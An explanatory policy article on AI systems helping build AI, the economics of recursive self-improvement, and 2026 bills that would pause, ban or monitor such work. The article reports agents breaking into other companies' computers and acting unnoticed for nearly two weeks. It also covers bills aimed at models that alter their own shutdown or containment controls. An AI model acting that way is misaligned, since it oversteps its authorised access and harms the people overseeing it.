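# Laws that pause the use of AI to build more capable AI: defining the restricted activity and closing its gaps

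## How AI systems take part in building new AI systems

AI-assisted AI development is the use of an AI system to design, train, test or improve another AI system or itself. By 2026 it had become everyday practice at the largest laboratories, and several bills and drafts from that year would forbid or pause some part of it. Anyone drafting a moratorium (a legal ban that lasts for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met) must define the conduct it forbids, which is hard because AI systems now help at every stage of development in different ways.

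The system being built is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Building the model also takes a good deal of other work, such as gathering data, trying out designs, testing, and writing the software through which people use the model. The new or improved system that results is called the successor system.

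### From raw data to a working product

Developers start by preparing training data. They gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and adjust the proportions of what remains. Existing models do much of the sorting, for instance by grading web pages for quality, and they also write some of the training material, which is called synthetic data. A developer who wants a model with better mathematics might have an existing one write a million problems with worked solutions, run a program that discards the wrong answers, and train the new model on the rest. In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. For example, a large model answers a hundred thousand legal questions, and a small one trains on those answers until it gives similar ones at a fraction of the cost. In both cases an older model passes ability to a newer one without writing any of its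 code, so a definition that covered only programming would miss it. People still choose what the model should be good at and which sources to trust. This stage may matter more than its reputation suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data.

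Next, researchers try out architectures (the arrangement of the network's layers and connections) and training recipes on small models, where mistakes waste little compute. Even so, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. AI systems are now very good at the part of this work that has a fixed target. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a test it repeats at each release. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result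 depends on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

Claude agents have also designed their own experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

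The main training run comes next, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous dataset. The run uses a great many chips, and people decide whether to start it and how much compute to give it. AI agents mostly monitor the run and fix problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) highlights technical help and run monitoring among the uses of coding agents that grew at the company between January and August 2026. Anthropic gives an example of repair work. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

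After its main training run, a model can continue text but does not yet behave as a useful assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, and much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on scored attempts at tasks. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program that comes with a set of tests. If the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in those three more likely. Over many thousands of tasks, the model improves even though nobody shows it a correct repair. An AI system can supply the tasks, or the scores where no simple test exists.

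An AI system can also run a whole post-training job. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol found the configuration, picked the chips, launched the training script and checked that it ran. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later added that Sol only had to adapt a configuration that mostly existed already from its own post-training. He estimated that without Sol the task would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. The task required little invention, but the researcher delegated a large share of the work to Sol. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sol's role is not mentioned in Luna's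 81-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and risks.

OpenAI has also tried pausing some of its own post-training. After its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it put further restrictions on one class of models, Astra, because of their possible skill at cyberattacks. Over the following week, Astra's share of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the fall. A moratorium that names only one class of model would probably shift chips to other models in the same way.

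Throughout this work, developers also evaluate models, testing them for ability and danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company used roughly 700,000 chip-hours before the launch of the GPT-5.6 family on automated red teaming, in which machines attack the model to find its weak points. Human testers and outside experts also took part. Models increasingly grade the results too. For example, a Claude judge decides whether a Claude coding session succeeded. People set the thresholds and decide whether a result is good enough for release.

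The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, turning it into an agent that can carry out many steps towards a goal. A better scaffold makes the system more capable without changing the model's weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, coding agents rewrote their own code, and a search procedure kept variants according to their scores on programming tests. Parts of that procedure stayed fixed. Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of failed research runs and asked it to fix the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the underlying faults.

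AI systems can help build new models even through work on deployment, which looks like the least worrying stage because the model is already finished. Serving a model more cheaply lets the same chips run more research agents. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes Sol rewriting the production kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with related kernel work, this cut serving costs by 20%. Sol also improved its own draft model, a small helper that guesses the next few fragments of text for the large model to check in one pass. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the helper's architecture, then launched the training and stepped in when hardware failed. This work made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI's engineers set the objective and built tools to verify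 the kernels.

### How much of the work has changed hands

The best-known figures measure how much code AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google put its share at 75% in April 2026. Both figures are self-reported and depend on what the company counts. Anthropic's covers lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither company's figure measures how much of the research AI systems do, because a line of code counts the same whether it implements a new idea or does a routine task.

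OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to the company, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. This account is also self-reported, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

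In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data have drifted from the kind a model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

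The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results, while the research team patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable prose. The agents' papers received grades of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals that failed and concluded that no such detector could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

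Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading, and that the graders may have favored their own answers. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, which makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

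The result's implications for a successor system depend on how much of frontier development is open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent that cannot write a publishable paper may still greatly speed up development of the next model. Anthropic has weaker evidence that models' judgement is also improving. In 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, a Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the person's 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

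### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a combination of agents, people, automated tests and chips, provided that each round's gains add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite itself. A rising share of AI-written code is not enough to show that such a loop is running. Anthropic reserves the term for the extreme case, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that the field has not reached it.

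Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that is easier to measure: could AI systems keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs? In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of better algorithms on capability} > 1$$

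They take the first quantity to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. If capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the third is about 6.5, because each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

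They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown any gain from AI help. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were estimating that it multiplied their output by four, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further one of about 6%, then 3%, and so on towards nothing. At 15%, each improvement would be as large as the last. They acknowledge that the calculation is rough. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to 15% than the average suggests.

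Legislators who want to act worry about oversight at least as much as about speed. When machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast", Representative George Whitesides warned in his office's release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. He says the government has no reliable way to track such work today, and his bill would have it monitor the work, not ban it. Some AI developers share the concern. Anthropic fears that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Those who doubt that the loop is strong yet can point to the 9%, the two rejected papers, and the bottlenecks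 that Cunningham and colleagues list: better algorithms may need ever more compute to produce gains, easy improvements run out, and good data may be scarce. These are reasons to doubt an imminent explosion, but they do much less to answer the worry about oversight, because a laboratory can hand over work faster than people can review it even while the loop stays below its threshold. Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

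## The bills and drafts, and what sets off each restriction

A law that restricts AI-assisted development needs a trigger, the fact that brings work under the law, such as the size of a training run, something a model can do, or the absence of a person checking the work. By early October 2026, members of Congress and the British Parliament had introduced or announced at least seven bills that would affect how companies build AI, but none had become law. Only two of the seven mainly target self-improving AI. The others would restrict large training runs, untested releases, data centers or dangerous systems, and would mostly cover AI-assisted development as a side effect.

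### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the widest reach. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill had moved past committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The act would pause work on advanced AI and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with a separate trigger for each.

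The trigger for the pause is compute. An advanced AI system is, in general, one whose training took at least $10^{25}$ integer or floating-point operations, the sums and multiplications that chips carry out. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. A leading chip of 2023 could sustain roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand such chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, while a university with 50 would need about 16 years.

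During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. "Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a ban. If Congress declined to fund the department, the pause would never end, and even a funded department nearly always has vacancies, so lawyers could dispute whether it was fully staffed. A drafter who wants a temporary pause could instead require the Secretary to certify that specified rules are in effect, and set a date on which the pause lapses unless Congress renews it.

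The pause would apply equally to human engineers who fine-tuned a covered model and to the operator of an AI agent that did so. Below the threshold, agents could still test architectures on small models, write synthetic data and speed up training code. Much of what goes into a successor system comes from such work. The OpenAI figures for 2024 suggest that experiments can together use far more compute than final training runs, although some single experiments may exceed the threshold. A laboratory could therefore spend the pause collecting improvements and then put them all into one large run on the day it ended. The pause would slow the automation of research much less than it would slow the development of large models.

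The word "modify", by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it covers a hospital that fine-tunes a large open model on its own discharge notes, and a developer who retrains a released model to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but removing a capability usually takes more training. The pause would need an exception for this kind of retraining.

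After the pause, the same threshold would determine who needed permission. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

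The trigger for the permanent ban is capability, and its definition changed within three weeks. The sponsors announced the "forthcoming" bill on 3 September in a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's accompanying summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Neither that release nor Stan's account of the bill text mentions easily modified systems.

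Both versions have an alternative test. In the summary, a system meets it if it can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining".

Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would remove the ban on a system that is as good as a competent professional, but no better, at programming, mathematics, experimental design and most other intellectual work. Such a system could do a research engineer's job, and a laboratory could run a hundred thousand copies of it. It might therefore be enough to set off recursive self-improvement without meeting the definition of superintelligence.

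Without the words about easy modification, a laboratory could also build a system that falls just short of the definition and add the missing tool, or a day of fine-tuning, later. Neither wording specifies how to count domains, or whether the human in the comparison is an average adult, a trained professional or the best in the world.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on whether a developer whose system has one of these characteristics must close the project or file a report. Casar presented the list to reporters as part of a ban. Stan, citing the section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

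Casar clearly wants the list to cover self-improvement. He said on the launch call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and in the release he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If a precursor does bring a ban, "modify its own functions" is the phrase that matters most for AI-assisted development, and it is too vague. An agent modifies its own functions when it edits its own scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol arguably did too when it redesigned the small draft model that speeds up its output. On that reading, the bill would ban systems already in commercial use.

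A narrower reading would cover only a model that changes its own weights without human involvement, so it would restrict almost nothing. It would also exclude Sol's post-training of Luna, because Luna is a different model. A drafter could close this gap by listing what the system must not change, such as weights, training data, scaffold or tools, and by adding "of itself or of another AI system". "Deceive humans" needs similarly careful drafting, since almost any chat model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one.

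### Bills that aim at self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. He had shared a summary with CNBC, but no bill text had surfaced a day later, when *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) described the plan. According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and a new agency had approved the activity. That agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it.

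Khanna defined self-improving AI as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" in an NBC interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He added that nobody can build it yet and that governments should act before anyone can. This makes the ban easier to support, because no company would have to stop anything it does now, but it also means the ban would cover very little. Laboratories hand work to AI a piece at a time, and the last human contribution may be a short prompt or a click on an approval button. A laboratory in which agents did 95% of the work could truthfully say that people still trained its models. Whether the ban ever applied would depend on how much human involvement was enough to exempt a project.

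The part about objectives, containment and shutdown controls is more promising. A shutdown control is a specific piece of software, so an auditor can compare it before and after a training run and look up who or what made any change. The auditor can't make a similar comparison to tell whether a model has "recursively self-improved".

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representative George Whitesides, would have the government monitor this kind of work without restricting it. A monitoring law can have a broad trigger because if its definition of self-improvement takes in too much, companies fill in unnecessary forms, whereas the same mistake in a ban stops useful work. Monitoring could also supply numbers that a later moratorium would need. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, relied on staff members' own estimates of how much AI had multiplied their output.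 A government that collected comparable figures from every large laboratory could see whether that multiplier was rising, though no laboratory would have to slow down if it was.

A Forbes column of 9 June 2026 describes a five-year "Artificial Intelligence Autonomous Development Moratorium Act" that regulates the activity itself. The text reportedly restricts work that materially advances AI systems and treats routine assistance, testing and documentation separately. It has no known sponsor or bill number, so it is safer to treat it as the columnist's illustration than as pending legislation. But any law that restricts AI-assisted development as an activity will have to distinguish between the same kinds of work.

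### Bills that act on release, data centers or security

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It has one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor and went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill prohibits deploying an advanced system without federal evaluation and sets a daily fine for violations.

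Deployment is a convenient point for a regulator to step in because product launches are public, but it comes late for AI-assisted development. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months to write code, run experiments and train the next model without deploying it in the ordinary sense. To cover that period, a law would have to define deployment to include a developer's own use of a model in AI research.

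Sanders had introduced a different kind of moratorium in March. S. 4214 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the ban also covers upgrades and applies to projects already under way. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws on federal AI safety review, economic and labor protections, community approval, and the environment and utilities. The Department of Energy would publish detailed quarterly reports on each AI data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to check them. The bill does not limit how people use the chips they already have.

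The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials intervene after a dangerous model exists. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled it in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved in a cyber incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. Because the trigger is an official's judgement, the bill could cover a self-improving system that falls outside any definition written in advance, but laboratories would not know beforehand which research is forbidden.

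In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted it. The bill would curb systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would also monitor and curtail precursors to these systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law.

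Under the British definition, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could defeat the authorities, which would be dangerous to test directly. The prosecutor would not have to compare the system with a human across hundreds of domains. Using AI to help build a successor would be lawful unless the system or a precursor met the definition, so the treatment of precursors would matter more than the headline ban.

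Two proposals from outside any legislature would intervene earlier in AI development. ControlAI's policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems, which avoids the problem with the word "self". The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would mainly limit large training runs and monitor chips. The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let a developer do more within any compute limit.

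| Text | Status in early October 2026 | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): pause | In committee | Training compute of at least $10^{25}$ operations | No training, modification, fine-tuning or new deployment until a department is staffed and has set rules |
| The same act: permanent ban | In committee | Performance above humans in most domains, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | No development or deployment; accounts differ on the treatment of precursors |
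| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced; summary only | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Ban until guardrails exist and an agency approves |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in the House | Work on self-improving AI | Government monitoring, no ban |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | In committee since September 2025 | Deployment of an advanced system | Federal evaluation as a condition |
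| Data-center moratorium (S. 4214) | In committee since March 2026 | Building or upgrading a large AI data center | Construction stops until Congress passes several laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unveiled in July 2026 | The government's finding that a model is too dangerous | Order to shut down or slow the model |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Private member's bill | Ability to defeat human authorities and so damage national security | Ban, with monitoring and limits on precursors |

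### Supporters and opponents

Sanders and Casar base their case on recent failures of control and on AI companies' own promises. In their September announcement, they cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, and criticise OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover what more than a thousand of its agents had done. They also say that all three companies once promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and Casar objects that companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he argues happens in no other industry.

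Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar bill as well as his own. He told NBC that some technology executives oppose him, while many engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic support him. According to Stan, Khanna based his bill on conversations with safety nonprofits, including MIRI, Palisade Research, and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI agents can do.

The Trump administration opposes mandatory limits of this kind. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring licenses before new models are released, though it includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard. At the United Nations in September, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He described AI as a race in which the United States is far ahead of China. Michael Kratsios, his science and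 technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could limit innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

The administration prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson also hopes any guardrails will be voluntary. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that he has argued Congress is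 "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" to understand the industry.

Johnson's argument has some force against a statute with fixed technical definitions, because Congress would struggle to keep them current. It is weaker against a law that lets an expert agency revise them, as both the Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's plan would. The companies have expertise, but they also have a commercial interest in continuing the work.

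Competition with China is the more serious objection. Critics warn that a slowdown would weaken the American position, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill instructs the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement, but the pause would begin at once whether or not other countries joined. Khanna replies that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and he wants a treaty with monitoring of frontier laboratories. He may be right about China's interests, but that does not show that either government could verify what the other's agents were doing inside a laboratory. To address the objection, a bill could start monitoring and licensing immediately and make the full pause depend on a matching foreign commitment, though a foreign government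 could then delay the pause by refusing to sign.

Some groups that worry about superintelligence also think the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The bill has little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority if they win both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original backers, has called for action on "day 1". The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce a new text, and its definitions could change again.

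Executive Order 14434, also signed on 29 September, complicates the vocabulary by directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the order, the new term includes everything under the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An agency could then use "super intelligence" for a spam filter while a statute used "artificial superintelligence" for something that could overthrow the government. The order gives Kratsios 60 days, until the end of November, to propose a legal definition. Drafters would do better to avoid the term and define the restricted systems or conduct directly.

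### Choosing a trigger

A legislator can tie a restriction to an activity, a capability, an amount of compute, a facility or an outcome. The bills mix these triggers, often without a stated reason, and each trigger has a different weakness when used to restrict AI-assisted development.

A trigger based on activity fits the target most closely because it restricts AI-assisted development itself. It would cover Sol's post-training of Luna whatever the size of either model, and distillation even if no agent wrote any code. But it would also cover using an autocomplete tool to finish a variable name in a training script. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, a literal ban would stop nearly all software work on models. An activity trigger therefore needs a test for how much the AI contributed and another for which work may continue.

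It is also hard for outsiders to check. The public learned of Sol's part in training Luna only because OpenAI chose to announce it. An inspector would need the agents' logs, the record of changes to the code, and some assurance that both were complete.

Capability is closer to what people fear. A rule against systems that can run AI research without supervision would apply however cheaply they were built, and would leave a huge but harmless weather model alone. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a ban on building such a system may not apply until the system exists. Test results also depend on which version evaluators get. Evaluators who tested the public Fable 5, whose research abilities Anthropic held back, would learn little about what a less restricted internal version could do. The law would have to give evaluators access to the strongest internal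 version, along with its tools and scaffold, and require tests during training so that a developer could stop before finishing a forbidden system.

Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it in advance, because it knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. An inspector can check the developer's claim against purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. But a fixed threshold covers less every year as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that needs $10^{25}$ operations today would need about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ in a year and $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the Secretary would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of the same ability. After two cuts, a thousand of the chips in the earlier example could reach the threshold in about a month, and the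 law would cover many more companies and universities.

A compute threshold also applies to the finished model, regardless of how a laboratory made it. It would treat a model designed by a human team and one designed almost entirely by agents alike if each took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. It would not cover a far smaller model that agents had designed from start to finish, or a better scaffold. Developers could also try to split a large run into smaller ones, so the law would need rules for adding them up.

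A facility trigger is easier still to check, because a large data center takes years to build, draws a great deal of power and shows up on satellite images. A moratorium on construction might slow the whole field in the long run, since both experiments and training need chips. But it would not restrict AI-assisted development in existing data centers, which AI can make more productive. If chip use fell in line with the 20% saving that Sol's kernel work helped to achieve, a laboratory could serve the same users with a fifth fewer chips and use the spare ones to run research agents. The moratorium would also block data centers meant for medical imaging or fraud detection. Inspecting facilities seems more useful than restricting their construction.

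An outcome trigger would impose a restriction after a measured result, such as a jump in the capability of successor systems or a rise in the pace of research. It would cover self-improvement by any route, including ones the drafters did not foresee, and would leave AI help unrestricted as long as it had little effect. For example, officials could maintain their own version of Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much each gain in capability speeds up research. A law could start a pause when the figure, recently about 9%, passed 12%, which would leave some room for error before the 15% threshold.

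The figure depends on what staff say about their own output, so a company that wanted to avoid a pause could encourage them to guess lower. It would also be hard to tell how much of a gain came from AI and how much from new chips, better data or a person's good idea. The systems responsible would already be in use by the time the estimate passed the limit.

Since these weaknesses differ, a law can use several triggers for separate jobs. Compute is well suited to identifying which companies to regulate. The law could cover any developer that has ever trained a system above $10^{25}$ operations, and then regulate how that developer uses AI in all its model development, including work on small models. It would define the forbidden conduct by the activity itself, and could use capability tests and measured outcomes to tighten or end the restriction. Under such a law, OpenAI could not escape by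 having a large model train a small one. But OpenAI would still need to know whether giving an agent a post-training job counts as restricted development when the agent mostly adapts an existing configuration, as Sol did with Luna.

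## Defining a material advance

Sol saved two OpenAI researchers perhaps two weeks of work when it post-trained Luna. If a law restricted any AI-assisted work that "materially advances" an AI system, as the draft in the Forbes column reportedly does, OpenAI's lawyers could not tell whether saving those two weeks meant the law covered Sol's work. "Materially advances" doesn't specify what must advance, what to compare it with, what must have caused the advance, or how large the advance must be.

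An advance might be in a model's capability, the cost of producing it, or the pace of research. Sol's kernel work, for example, made OpenAI's models cheaper to serve without making them more capable. A law that counted only capability would not cover such work, even though it frees chips for research, but counting every improvement would cover a developer who asked an agent to tidy an error message. A reasonable middle course is to count capability and training efficiency, meaning the capability a developer can get from a given amount of training compute.

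Whether a model counts as a material advance can depend on which model it is compared with. Luna is smaller than Sol and probably not an advance on it, but it may be a large advance on the small model that OpenAI sold before it. The fairer comparison is with the developer's best earlier system of similar running cost, because cheap models that do most of what an expensive one can do let a laboratory run many more agents. If the law compares each version with the one just before it, a developer can keep improving a system in small steps without ever making a material advance. Comparing each version with the best system that existed on the day the law took effect avoids this.

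Causation is harder to define. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to filter training data, an agent writes the filter and runs two hundred experiments, and the next model scores higher. A court would normally ask whether the gain would have happened without the AI. The developer could almost always say yes, because its staff could have run the experiments by hand given a year. The legal test should therefore be whether the developer would have had the gain by the same date without the AI. In Luna's case, the gain would have come about two weeks later, so the remaining question is whether two weeks is enough to matter.

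### Four ways to fix the amount

Legislators could name a set of benchmarks and restrict any AI contribution that raises a successor's score by, say, five percentage points. The main advantage of benchmarks is that outsiders can rerun them. But the significance of a five-point gain depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, and a model that already scores 97% cannot gain five points at all. Models are also quickly approaching the maximum score on tests of AI research skill. According to a thread discussed in *wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong, one Anthropic system card described all of the company's own tests of this kind as close to saturation. Developers can also train models to do well on whatever tests a statute names.

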